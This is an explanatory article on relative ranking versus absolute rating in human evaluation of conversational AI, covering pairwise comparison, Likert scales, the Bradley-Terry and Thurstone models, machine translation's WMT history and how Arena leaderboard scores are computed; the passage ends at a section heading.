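# Relative ranking and absolute rating in the human evaluation of conversational AI

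## What do judges do when they rank systems, and what when they rate responses?

Relative ranking and absolute rating are the two main ways human judges evaluate conversational AI, such as chatbots and assistants like ChatGPT. In relative ranking, judges order two or more outputs without saying how good any of them is. In absolute rating, a judge scores one output against a stated scale or criterion. Developers use the results to decide which version of a system to release, and researchers use them to show that a new method improves on an old one.

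Human judges are slow and expensive, but open conversation has no answer key. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) gives the example of "What are you doing tonight?", which has many good answers that share almost no words, so a program that counts matching words cannot score them. Language models now do part of the judging, using the same two methods. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) calls scoring a single conversation "pointwise" and choosing between two "pairwise".

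Ranking and rating differ in how many systems' outputs a judge sees at once. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form on which researchers record how they ran an evaluation, calls an assessment absolute if evaluators see the output of one system at a time, and relative if they see the outputs of several systems together.

### One question, three answers

Suppose a user asks three chatbots how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Chatbot A answers, "About six minutes, starting from boiling water. Then hold it under the cold tap so that it stops cooking." Chatbot B answers, "Ten minutes." Chatbot C answers, "Eggs are so versatile! Do you like them best boiled, poached or scrambled?" A has answered the question, B has given a time that makes the yolk hard, and C has given no time.

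In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two of these answers, without the chatbots' names, and picks the better one. A should beat both of the others. The result between B and C depends on the judge, since some will prefer an attempt at an answer, even one that would spoil the egg, and others will prefer pleasant chat. A system's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Some researchers, such as Li and colleagues, require the judge to choose a winner, while *ChatEval* (Sedoc, Ippolito and colleagues, 2019) allows ties.

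Several of the first papers on neural chatbots used this protocol. In *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses* (2015), five annotators judged each pair of responses by answering "Which is better?" In *A Neural Conversational Model* (2015), four people compared a new neural chatbot with the older CleverBot on 200 questions, and a result counted if three of the four agreed. The new chatbot won 97 questions and CleverBot won 60. Another 20 were ties, and the judges disagreed on the other 23. Public voting sites now run the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, read replies from two anonymous models and vote. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported more than 240,000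 votes after the site's first months.

Comparing every pair of chatbots takes three comparisons for three chatbots, but 45 for ten. A judge can save some of this work by ranking several outputs at once, since ranking A first, B second and C third settles all three pairs. For *Empathy-R1* (2025), a paper on a chatbot for mental health support, 20 members of the public ranked the anonymous replies of all the competing models in each of 100 cases. The paper reports each model's average rank and how often it came first or in the top two.

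In best-worst choice, the judge names only the best answer and the worst. With three answers this gives the full order, since the remaining one must be in the middle. With five, the middle three remain unordered, but the judge avoids what are probably the hardest decisions. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, applied the method to answers from three chatbots.

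For an absolute rating, the judge sees one answer alone, such as B's. Judges usually rate it on a Likert scale, which has a few ordered points, usually five, often labelled with words. *The RLLChatbot* (2018) reports that the labels in the 2017 ConvAI competition ran from "very bad" (1) to "very good" (5). On that scale, a judge who cooks might give A a 5, B a 2 and C a 1. A judge who does not cook, and has no other answer to compare with B's, might well give B a 4.

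Two competitions made such ratings the standard measure of chatbots in the late 2010s. In the Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for university teams, owners of an Alexa device talked to a randomly chosen "socialbot" and then gave one to five stars for how they felt about "speaking with this socialbot again" (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018, *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*). In ConvAI2, held in 2018, paid workers chatted briefly with a system and answered "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale from 1 to 4. The winner averaged 3.11, compared with 3.48 for human conversation partners (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019, *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*).

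An evaluation can use a Likert scale and still be relative. In *Conversing by Reading* (2019), judges rated the statement that one of two outputs was better than the other, on a five-point scale from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree". They were making a pairwise comparison, but could also show how strong their preference was.

A continuous scale replaces the five points with a slider, usually from 0 to 100. The judge might put A at 90, B at 20 and C at 5, and could still give a slightly better answer than A's a 94, whereas on a five-point scale A would already have the top score. In a similar method used by Santhanam and Shaikh, judges typed a number from 0 to 999, knowing that a reply written by a person counted as 100. A fixed reference like this, which ties scores to something outside the systems being compared, is called an anchor.

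The coarsest rating is a yes/no label. A judge asked "Does the answer state a boiling time?" would label A, B and C yes, yes and no. A judge asked "Is the time right?" would label them yes, no and no. Participants in the 2017 ConvAI competition gave such labels when they voted individual responses up or down during the chat.

A rubric is a written description of what earns each score on each criterion. In the egg example, a response might earn two points for correctness if it gives a time that leaves the yolk soft, one if it gives a time that does not, and none if it gives no time. A would get two points, B one and C none, and two judges using the same rubric would have less to disagree about. The questionnaire in *What makes a good conversation?* (2019) is partly like a rubric, since every option on it has its own wording. The options for how much the chatbot tried to get to know the user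 run from "Didn't ask about me at all" to "Asked about me too much", so the highest point on that scale is not the best one.

### What the judge reads, and what the question is

People often speak as if comparison meant reading single replies and rating meant talking to the chatbot. The two things are independent. The unit of judgement can be one response to a fixed prompt, each turn of a running conversation, or a whole conversation. If the user comes back to say that the egg was hard, and A repeats its first answer word for word, a judge who sees only single responses will never know. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had judges both compare and rate, at the level of the turn and of the conversation:

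| | Each turn | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The judge chats, sees two possible replies at every turn and picks one; the chat continues from it | The judge reads two finished conversations side by side and picks the better speaker |
| Rating | The judge chats with one system and marks whether each reply is engaging, human-like or interesting | At the end of that chat, the judge scores the system from 1 to 5 |

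In three of the table's four cells the judge takes part in the conversation, while in the fourth the judge reads a log of someone else's. Logs are convenient because researchers can reuse them years later to compare with a new system. But a reader doesn't need anything from the system, and may not see the conversation as the participant did. In ConvAI2 the organisers reread a sample of chats with the two best systems, without knowing which system was which. The participants had given these chats averages of 3.29 and 2.8. One reader gave 2.78 and 2.47, and the other gave 2.71 and 2, so both readers gave lower scores but ranked the systems in the same order. This is weak evidence, because there were only two readers and two systems, and the readers differed from the participants in being researchers as well as in reading logs. Still, it is an early sign that a change of judge may change the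 scores without changing the order.

Judges can be asked about their overall preference or about one quality. A system may well win on friendliness and lose on everything else. Smith and colleagues asked separately which system a judge would prefer for a long conversation, which sounded more human and which was more interesting. In the Alexa Prize, ordinary users gave the socialbots an average of 3 stars for the whole experience, while recruits Amazon asked to rate engagement gave 2.4. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that people give lower ratings when they scrutinise one quality, although the two averages also came from different groups of people.

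### What the answers are worth as data

A ranking is ordinal data, which means it records order but not distance. The ranking "A, B, C" is the same whether B was nearly as good as A or much worse. Interval data, such as temperatures in degrees Celsius, have equal steps, and an average strictly makes sense only when the steps are equal. Likert scores are numbers, but nobody has shown that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. According to *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), scholars have argued for nearly a century over whether to treat such scores as interval data.

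The dispute can change which system is judged better. Suppose chatbot A scores 3 and 3 on two cooking questions, and chatbot B scores 5 and 2. B has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. But if a 2 means a ruined meal and a 3 means an edible one, the difference between 2 and 3 may matter more to the user than the difference between 3 and 5, which would make A the better chatbot. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) gives the general condition under which averaging Likert scores reverses the true preference between two systems.

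Researchers judge a protocol by its reliability, its validity and its sensitivity, and it can have any of these without the others.

Reliability is how far a protocol gives the same result when it is repeated or the judges change. If five judges give B a 2 today and five others give it a 2 next week, the rating is reliable. *Conversational AI* (2018) reports that in the Alexa Prize, the rankings of the socialbots by users' ratings and by the official judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Smith and colleagues found the scores themselves less reliable, as they depended heavily on the day they were collected.

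Validity is how far a protocol measures what it is said to measure. Five judges who have never boiled an egg may all give B top marks for its confidence, in which case their ratings are perfectly reliable but do not measure correctness. Li and colleagues chose the wording of their questions by how well judges agreed. When judges chose the more interesting of two speakers, agreement ranged from 69.6% with the worst wording to 86.7% with the best, but Li and colleagues note that high agreement does not guarantee that judges understood the question as intended. Validity failed more plainly in ConvAI2, where volunteers could also chat with the systems online. One volunteer typed little except "Bye" and gave the conversation 5 out of 5, while a sensible chat about dogs got a 4. Dinan and colleagues found so many senseless conversations in the volunteer data that they discounted those results altogether.

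Sensitivity is how readily a protocol detects a real difference between systems for a given amount of judging. Suppose A's maker releases a new version whose answer adds that a large egg needs another minute. If both versions get a 5 on a five-point scale, the ratings don't show the improvement, but a judge who sees the two answers side by side may notice it. Similarly, in five user studies by Venkatesh and colleagues, participants gave more than one of three socialbots the same score, yet had a clear order of preference among them.

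A large number of judges can detect differences between systems even when they disagree with one another. Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020), in *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, collected pairwise comparisons on prompts such as "Is the sky blue or black?" Agreement between their judges was poor, between 0.1 and 0.5 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The main differences in the resulting ranking of ten systems were still statistically significant, because opposing errors tend to cancel out over many votes.

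### Which is better, and is it good enough?

Comparisons show which system is better, while a rating can show whether a system is good enough, provided that some point on the scale is defined as good enough. The Alexa Prize defined one. *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020) describes the prize's grand challenge as a socialbot that could converse for 20 minutes and earn at least 4 out of 5 from the people talking to it. A team could beat every rival and still not meet that standard.

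Pairwise comparison cannot record that kind of failure. Without A in the egg example, either B or C wins, though neither helps the cook. One of the sample questions in *A Neural Conversational Model* was "Who are you crazy about?" The neural chatbot replied, "You're the one who's crazy", CleverBot replied, "Who are you?", and the judges called it a tie. A tie between two excellent replies would have counted the same way.

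Arena voters can choose either model, a tie, or "both are bad", an option LMArena told users was for when the responses "aren't up to your standards". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) gives a simple model of how people vote. Let *q*ₐ and *q*_b be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and *r* the lowest quality the voter accepts. If the larger of *q*ₐ and *q*_b is below *r*, the vote is "both are bad". Otherwise, A wins if *q*ₐ is greater than *q*_b. The threshold *r* determines whether either answer is acceptable but doesn't affect which one is better.

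Judges' ratings of responses can change separately from their rankings of systems, and on Arena they did. Chen and colleagues tracked votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner stayed flat in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

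## Why can a ranking not show whether any system is useful?

A judge who compares two answers responds to the difference between them, so whatever the answers have in common does not affect the vote. In the egg example, B and C both gave answers that were useless to the cook. Suppose both chatbots improve, so that B says "Six minutes" and C still chats about eggs but adds "about six minutes for a soft yolk". The cook can now use either answer. Judges who like brevity will still vote for B, judges who like friendliness will still vote for C, and the votes may split as they did before. Somebody who has only the votes cannot tell whether they came from the useful answers or the useless ones.

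A thousand extra judges would give a more precise estimate of how often B beats C, but their votes would still measure only the difference between B and C, not whether either is useful. Adding more chatbots to the ranking helps only if somebody already knows, from another source, how good one of them is.

Even a lopsided vote does not show that the winning answer is useful, because judges can consistently prefer one useless answer to another. Suppose a cook asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and one system answers "Ten minutes" while the other answers "Boil it for an hour." Judges would choose the first answer almost every time, though neither would produce a soft yolk.

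### The Bradley-Terry model

The argument becomes exact in the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. The model gives each system *i* a single score, *s*ᵢ, and assumes that the probability of a win depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)))

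Here exp(*x*) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. If the scores are equal, exp(0) is 1 and each system wins half the time. A lead of one point gives a win rate of 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%.

Researchers usually have the votes and use the model to find the scores that make those votes most probable. With two systems, if A won 73 of 100 votes against B, the best estimate of A's lead is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1. With more systems, a computer adjusts all the scores together until they fit the votes as well as possible.

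Now add the same number *c* to every score. The difference between any two systems becomes

(*s*ᵢ + *c*) − (*s*ⱼ + *c*) = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ

and *c* has gone. Every win probability is the same as before. The model treats votes as independent, so the probability of a whole set of votes is the product of the probabilities of the single votes, and that is the same too. The shifted scores therefore fit the data exactly as well as the original ones, whether there are a hundred votes or a hundred million. The software has to pick a value of *c* by convention, for instance by making the scores average zero or by giving one chosen system a fixed score. A positive score under such a convention means "above the average of this group" or "above the chosen system", and not "good".

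Asking judges to rank many outputs at once has the same limitation. In the usual extension of the model to full rankings, the probability that system *i* comes first is exp(*s*ᵢ) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the systems. Adding *c* to every score multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(*c*), so the probability does not change. The same calculation, applied to the systems that remain, gives the probabilities for each later place, so those do not change either.

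### The same votes, from good chatbots and bad ones

Suppose there are three sets of three chatbots. The strong set has scores of 5, 4 and 3, the middling set 1, 0 and −1, and the weak set −3, −4 and −5. Suppose also that kitchen tests of their answers show that a chatbot with score *s* gives a useful answer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)). A chatbot with a score of 0 then gives a useful answer half the time.

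| Set | Scores | First beats second | Second beats third | First beats third | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5, 4, 3 | 73% | 73% | 88% | 99%, 98%, 95% |
| Middling | 1, 0, −1 | 73% | 73% | 88% | 73%, 50%, 27% |
| Weak | −3, −4, −5 | 73% | 73% | 88% | 5%, 2%, 1% |

A cook who asked 100 questions would get about one useless answer from the best strong chatbot and about 95 from the best weak one, yet the judges' votes would look the same for both groups of chatbots. The Bradley-Terry model does not include the formula for usefulness, and the votes provide no evidence for or against it, so all the information about how useful the chatbots are came from results in the kitchen.

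If judges compared chatbots from different sets, the votes would quickly show that the strong set is better, because the best strong chatbot leads the best weak one by eight points and would win more than 99.9% of the time. But if we subtracted 10 from all nine scores, they would fit the votes equally well. The best chatbot would then have a score of −5, and its answers would be useful less than 1% of the time. Comparing across sets therefore determines the sets' positions relative to each other, but not the overall level of the scores.

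Evaluators of chatbots have run into the same problem. GPT-4 once had a score of 1162 on Chatbot Arena. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) points out that this score does not show whether the model makes things up 1% of the time or 50%.

### Thurstone's arbitrary zero

The property is older than the Bradley-Terry model. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure things for which no ruler exists, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens and children's drawings. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, starts from the observation that people who judge the same pair twice do not always give the same verdict. A specimen therefore makes a slightly different impression each time, and the impressions scatter around a typical value in a bell curve. The judge prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. From this Thurstone obtained

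*S*₁ − *S*₂ = *x*₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂)

*S*₁ and *S*₂ are the typical values of the two specimens, σ₁ and σ₂ measure how widely the impressions of each one scatter, and *r* is the correlation between the two impressions. The bell curve is used to convert the win rate to *x*₁₂, so a win rate of 50% gives 0 and 73% gives about 0.61. In the simplest version, every specimen has the same scatter, which serves as the unit, *r* is zero, and the equation becomes *S*₁ − *S*₂ = 1.4142 *x*₁₂. A specimen that wins 73% of the time is then about 0.87 units ahead.

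The bell curve differs slightly from the curve in the Bradley-Terry model, but again only the difference between the typical values appears. Thurstone therefore wrote that "the origin of the psychological scale is arbitrary" and set one of the specimens at zero. Decades later, Thurstone's *The Measurement of Value* mentions a laboratory experiment to find the true zero point of a scale of utility.

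The correlation *r* helps explain why people accept this loss. Thurstone noted that a judge in a generous mood will see both specimens as a little better than usual. If the mood lifts both equally, it cancels out and does not affect which one wins. A rating would rise with the judge's mood, so comparisons are more robust when some judges are harsh and others lenient. But the same cancellation removes information about how good the specimens are, so a generous judge's votes on two poor specimens cannot be distinguished from a strict judge's votes on two good ones.

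A researcher could not infer the level of quality from votes alone even if real judges, unlike those in the models, behaved differently at different levels. People may find it harder to separate two excellent answers than two poor ones, which Thurstone's equation can represent because σ can differ from specimen to specimen. Close votes would then hint that the answers were excellent, but they would also occur if the two systems were simply much alike. To infer the level, the researcher would have to know beforehand how judges' ability to discriminate changes with quality, and finding that out requires some measure of quality other than the votes.

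### What else the votes leave out

The middling set in the table shows that a win rate does not measure how much better the winner is for the user. In every set the best chatbot beats the worst 88% of the time, but it gives only four more useful answers per hundred questions in the strong set, compared with 46 more in the middling set. A lead of one Bradley-Terry point means winning 73% of judges' votes. How many eggs that lead saves depends on where the chatbots are on the scale.

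Even equal win rates need not mean equal differences in perceived quality. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gave an example where specimen B beats specimen A 71% of the time and specimen C beats B 71% of the time, but one gap is one and a half times as large as the other. Judges' impressions vary more for some specimens than for others, and the more they vary, the larger the gap must be for judges to notice it equally often. The Bradley-Terry model does not let this variation differ between systems, so it would give A, B and C evenly spaced scores.

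Comparisons can also miss progress. If every chatbot in a comparison gains two points, no win rate changes. If the others improve and one does not, its win rate falls although its answers are as good as before. For example, the strong chatbot with a score of 4 has rivals with scores of 5 and 3. It wins 27% of votes against the first and 73% against the second, or half overall. If each rival gains two points, its win rate drops to 16%, although 98% of its answers are still useful. Researchers can detect such progress by keeping an old, unchanged system in the pool, because its falling win rate measures how much the others have improved, though not how useful they were at the start.

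Counting ties does not show how good the systems are either, because in the usual versions of the model that allow ties, the probability of a tie also depends only on the difference between the scores. Arena's "both are bad" votes do provide some of this information, but only because each one is also an absolute rating of the two responses.

Rankings give the order of the systems and the probability that one beats another, including pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in each case. The model multiplies them to get odds of about 7 to 1 for A against C, or 88%. Thurstone later recalled looking for a theory that could do this by restoring proportions erased from a table of preferences. Researchers can check the prediction by asking judges to compare A with C. If A won only 60% of those votes, the model would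 be wrong for these chatbots, perhaps because judges attend to friendliness in one pair and correctness in another. Votes can therefore show that the model fits badly, but not whether the overall level of the scores is right, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

Rankings also identify the best of the available candidates, at least for the judges, questions and criterion used. But machine translation researchers relied on rankings for a decade and found that knowing the best candidate was not enough, even for an annual competition.

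### How machine translation met the limit

WMT is a yearly workshop, later a conference, where research groups' translation systems are compared on the same texts. In 2006 its judges rated translations on separate five-point scales for fluency and adequacy (how much of the original's meaning survives). In 2007 the organisers tried both ratings and rankings. For the rankings, a judge ordered up to five translations of one sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed.

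*(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) reports that judges agreed less when rating translations than when ranking them. Two judges gave the same translation the same fluency score 40% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random scoring. On kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fluency reached 0.25, adequacy 0.23 and ranking 0.37. Ranking was also faster, at 20 seconds a sentence against 26 for the two ratings. Judges had no guidance on, for example, how many errors separate "Good English" from "Non-native English". Callison-Burch and colleagues noticed that many judges were using the scales to rank the translations anyway, and recommended replacing the ratings with rankings.

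WMT followed that advice. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation*, by Bojar, Buck and colleagues, lists sentence ranking in every campaign from 2007 to 2016. The organisers treated a ranking of five translations as ten pairwise comparisons. In 2016 they turned these comparisons into scores with TrueSkill, another model in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between scores.

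WMT's rankings identified the best system for each language pair every year, but they could not show whether the best system of 2012 was any better than the best of 2007, because the systems and texts had changed and judges had only compared entries from the same year. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) made this their main complaint in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* They also objected that a ranking ignores how bad the bad translations are. A system that translates nine sentences out of ten slightly better than its competitor, and the tenth as nonsense, has a win rate of 90%, but it might rank lower if judges could account for how bad the tenth translation was.

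Graham and colleagues instead showed judges one translation at a time. People recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, moved an unnumbered 100-point slider to show how far they agreed that "the text is fluent English", or that the translation adequately expressed the meaning of a human one. To catch careless workers, the researchers mixed in translations that they had damaged on purpose, by moving two words or deleting a phrase, and excluded anyone who did not reliably score these lower than the undamaged versions. Slightly more than half the workers passed, and they supplied about 140,000 ratings. About 99% of the workers who passed showed no significant difference between their average scores for a set of translations and for exact repeats of it.

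The workers rated the best systems of 2007 and 2012 for seven language pairs, each on its own year's texts. Since the texts might have become harder, Graham and colleagues also took one current system, ran it on both sets of texts, and had the workers rate its output too. The average scores were:

| | Fluency | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Best 2007 systems, 2007 texts | 53.5 | 54.0 |
| Best 2012 systems, 2012 texts | 58.0 | 56.0 |
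| Current system, 2007 texts | 64.1 | 65.0 |
| Current system, 2012 texts | 58.2 | 56.7 |

The best systems' fluency scores had risen by 4.5 points. But the current system scored 5.9 points lower on the 2012 texts than on the 2007 texts, which suggests that the later texts were harder by about that much. Adding the two figures gives an estimated fluency improvement of 10.4 points. The same calculation for adequacy, 2.0 plus 8.3, gives 10.3.

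Most of the gain therefore comes from the correction, about four fifths of it for adequacy. For Spanish to English, the uncorrected adequacy score fell from 59.0 to 55.7, and the correction turns this into a gain of 7.8. The correction assumes that the harder texts would have lowered every system's score by as much as they lowered the current one's. That may well be wrong for a much weaker system, which might lose more on difficult sentences, or less if it was already failing on easy ones. Gains also varied widely between language pairs. Czech to English gained more than 20 points on both scales, while English to German gained nothing in fluency and 2.9 points in adequacy. BLEU, an automatic score that counts word sequences shared with a human translation, showed an average gain of 13.5 points, but 11.4 of them came from the same kind of correction, so BLEU is not an independent check on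 the assumption.

It is worth rearranging the sum. The estimated gain in fluency equals

(58.0 − 58.2) − (53.5 − 64.1) = −0.2 + 10.6 = 10.4

The best systems of 2007 were 10.6 points behind the current system on the same texts, and the best systems of 2012 were only 0.2 points behind. The estimate is the difference between these two gaps, so it would not have changed if all the workers had scored everything on the 2012 texts 20 points higher. Judges could have obtained a version of it just by comparing each year's best system with the current one, but WMT's rankings had lacked a system that took part in both years. Only the ratings could show that the best translations of 2012 scored 58 on a scale of agreement that the text was fluent English. The study did not set a pass mark, so it did not establish whether 58 was enough for someone trying to read a foreign newspaper.

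### WMT changes its method

In 2016 WMT ran the sliders, under the name "direct assessment", alongside its rankings. The two methods produced very similar results. Systems' scores under the two methods correlated at 0.920 to 0.997 for the six language pairs into English, and at 0.975 for English to Russian. In the slides *Direct Assessment*, Graham (2016) proposed using ratings alone, mainly for practical reasons. Direct assessment seemed to need about half the annotation time, and paid workers could do all the judging of translations into English, which the researchers themselves had done until then.

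WMT changed its official evaluation method in 2017. Bojar, Graham and Kamran (2017), in *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task*, also cite fairness as a reason, because when several translations share a screen, a translation suffers if it often appears beside very good ones. *Findings of the 2018 conference on machine translation WMT18* (2018), the organisers' report, lists the evaluation of absolute quality as the new method's first advantage, followed by crowdsourcing with quality control. WMT's decision is therefore some evidence that its organisers wanted information about absolute quality that rankings had not given them. It is not evidence that they would have paid more for this information, since the new method cost less.

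WMT's official scores lose some of the information in absolute ratings because they are standardized. The organisers take each judge's ratings, subtract that judge's average and divide by that judge's spread. This stops a harsh judge from dragging down the systems that judge happened to see, but it also sets every judge's average to zero. If every system improved and every judge's ratings rose by ten points as a result, the standardized scores would not change. Bradley-Terry scores would also miss the improvement, because they too are unaffected by a rise shared by all systems. To see a change in level, a reader needs the raw averages, which WMT published alongside the official scores.

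The raw averages may not be fully reliable either. According to *Findings of the 2018 conference on machine translation WMT18*, judges are known to "calibrate" their use of the scale to the general quality of the translations they see. WMT gave each judge an equal share of every system's output so that this would affect all systems equally. That keeps the ranking fair, but an equal shift in every system's scores would still make the averages wrong as measures of absolute quality.

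Ratings can always be turned into comparisons, but comparisons can't be turned into ratings without further information. Bojar and colleagues converted ratings into comparisons for five language pairs that had too few ratings per sentence. When two translations of the same sentence had scores more than 25 points apart, they counted the higher-scoring translation as the winner. They dropped all other pairs of translations. For English to Czech, this turned 67,404 pairs of ratings into 32,810 comparisons.

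### Is the best available system enough?

A reasonable objection is that a user can only choose among the chatbots that exist. If A is the best of them, the user should choose A, whether it is useful 99% of the time or 5%.

The objection holds when the user has to pick one of the candidates and they all cost the same. Many decisions developers make are like this. A company choosing between two versions of an update to its chatbot needs to know which is better, and a comparison shows this directly. Researchers who want to show that a new method improves on an old one are in a similar position. If the old system is known to be good enough, a win over it even suggests that the new one is too, provided that judges prefer answers for the qualities that make them useful rather than for, say, their length.

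It fails as soon as using none of the candidates is an option. Suppose that a useful answer saves the cook one minute of looking in a cookbook, and that a useless one costs ten minutes and an egg, or ten minutes in all if eggs are free. If *p* is the share of useful answers, asking the chatbot saves time on average only when

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 10

which means when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. Every chatbot in the strong set passes, and the cook should take the best. In the middling set even the winner, at 73%, wastes more time than it saves. The ranking is the same in both sets and names the right chatbot in both, but in the middling set the right decision is to open the cookbook.

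The objection also fails when the better system costs more. Moving from the second-best chatbot to the best gives about one more useful answer in a hundred in the strong set and 23 more in the middling set. The win rate is 73% in both cases, so a user can't tell from it whether the better chatbot is worth a higher subscription. Someone who will use the winner regardless also can't tell whether to check its answers, which makes little sense when 99% of them are useful and a great deal when 73% are.

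Adding the cookbook as a candidate can make a ranking more informative because the user already knows how useful the cookbook is. If judges prefer the cookbook's page to every chatbot's answer, the user learns something that no comparison among chatbots could have shown. But the user's knowledge of how useful the cookbook is did not come from the votes.

Today's leading chatbots are obviously useful for many purposes, but people know this from using and testing them, not from their rankings. A chatbot that is good enough to explain how to boil an egg may not be good enough to check a tax return. Users' expectations also change, as those of Arena's voters did, so a system can keep its rank while falling below what its users will accept.

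## How should the score on a public voting leaderboard be read?

On November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's ranking of chat models with a score of 1,527. By then, Arena had collected 9.24 million votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). The scores come entirely from comparisons between models, so each is meaningful only relative to the others. The difference between two models' scores predicts how often Arena's voters would prefer one to the other.

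### From votes to scores

Arena's founders, Chiang and colleagues, considered asking for ratings but decided against it because they could hardly hold so many different users to one consistent rubric. Instead, users vote for one of two anonymous models, for a tie or for "both are bad", and they can keep chatting before they vote if neither reply is clearly better. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts only if the user casts it before seeing the models' names. Votes from "Side by Side" mode, where users choose the models, don't count.

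Arena also discards some votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter that thins out prompts users send repeatedly, such as a popular riddle, which removes about 10% of votes. Another filter removes conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering, which make up less than 4%. Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded people whose voting looks arbitrary.

Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the remaining votes. Until December 2023 it used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' scores after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, who improve with practice, but most chatbots stay the same until their makers replace them. Chiang and colleagues therefore switched to fitting all the votes at once, and the scores became much more stable. Arena now also gives less weight to each vote on a pair of models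 that appears often, so that the most frequently shown models don't dominate the fit.

People still call the results "Elo scores" because Arena kept the chess scale, on which

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)/400))

*R*_A and *R*_B are the two models' scores. The formula is the Bradley-Terry curve in different units, with one Bradley-Terry point equal to about 174 Arena points. Only differences between scores matter, so the scale needs a chosen reference point. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* fixes Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, at 1,114 and measures every other model relative to it.

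A different choice gives very different numbers. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its open-source ranking software, includes a short sample program that fits votes from 2025 without that anchor and gives the top model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a score of 1,124. Vicuna-33B, a much weaker model, had a score of 1,093 on Arena in December 2023. Comparing these two scores would make the models look nearly equal, though Gemini 2.5 Pro is 95th and Vicuna-33B is 375th on the November 2026 list.

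The last step is style control, which is meant to stop models from gaining points through long or heavily formatted answers. Arena adds a term to the model for the difference in style between the two replies:

log-odds that A wins = (*s*_A − *s*_B) + β(*x*_A − *x*_B)

Here *s* is a chatbot's score in Bradley-Terry units, *x* measures a feature of its reply, such as length, and β is the effect of that feature on votes. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, but A wins 60% of the votes only because it writes longer answers. The plain model would give A a lead of 70 points. If, in votes on other pairs, longer replies generally win 60% of the time at that difference in length, the style-controlled model attributes the whole lead to length and gives both chatbots the same score. Whether that is fairer depends on whether the extra length helped the reader, which can't be determined from the votes.

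Arena uses the same technique against other biases. Since May 2026 it has counted votes from some one-model chats that it converts into comparisons partway through. In these chats, voters tended to favour the reply on the left, and a model had an advantage if models from the same developer had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to correct for each bias.

### What happens to "both are bad"

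When Arena adopted the Bradley-Terry model, Chiang and colleagues explained that a tie would count as half a win and half a loss, but they did not give a separate rule for "both are bad". Arena's earlier Elo code gave each model 0.5 whether the vote was a tie or "both are bad", according to lines a user quoted in *Human level representation?*, a discussion on the AI platform Hugging Face.

If the current software also counts "both are bad" votes as ties, the leaderboard discards the only direct evidence of whether an answer was good enough. Suppose 100 cooks compare two chatbots, and 40 vote for A, 20 for B and 40 for a tie. Each tie counts as half a win, so A scores 40 + 20 = 60 out of 100, a lead of 70 rating points. If the last 40 cooks had voted "both are bad" instead, A would still lead by 70 points, even though those 40 cooks had rejected both answers.

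Counting the "both are bad" votes differently changes the gap between the scores but still doesn't show how good the answers are. If Arena dropped these votes, A would have 40 wins out of 60 and a lead of 120 points. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database that includes Arena's data, codes "both are bad" as 0, the same as a loss, so an answer that the voter rejected along with its rival looks like one that lost to its rival.

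The better remedy would be to publish the share of "both are bad" votes next to the scores. Arena's leaderboard lists each model's score, cost per task and price, but not this share. It could be calculated from the 140,000 conversations that LMArena released in 2025, which label these votes separately, and Chen and colleagues published the trend for pairs of unchanged models. A figure for each model would be fair only if every model faced the same opponents. Voters choose "both are bad" only when both answers fail, so a hopeless chatbot that always met excellent rivals would hardly ever receive such a vote.

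Even this information is missing from the converted chats that Arena has counted since May 2026, because Arena uses only their votes for A or B and ignores users who skip.

### What a gap means

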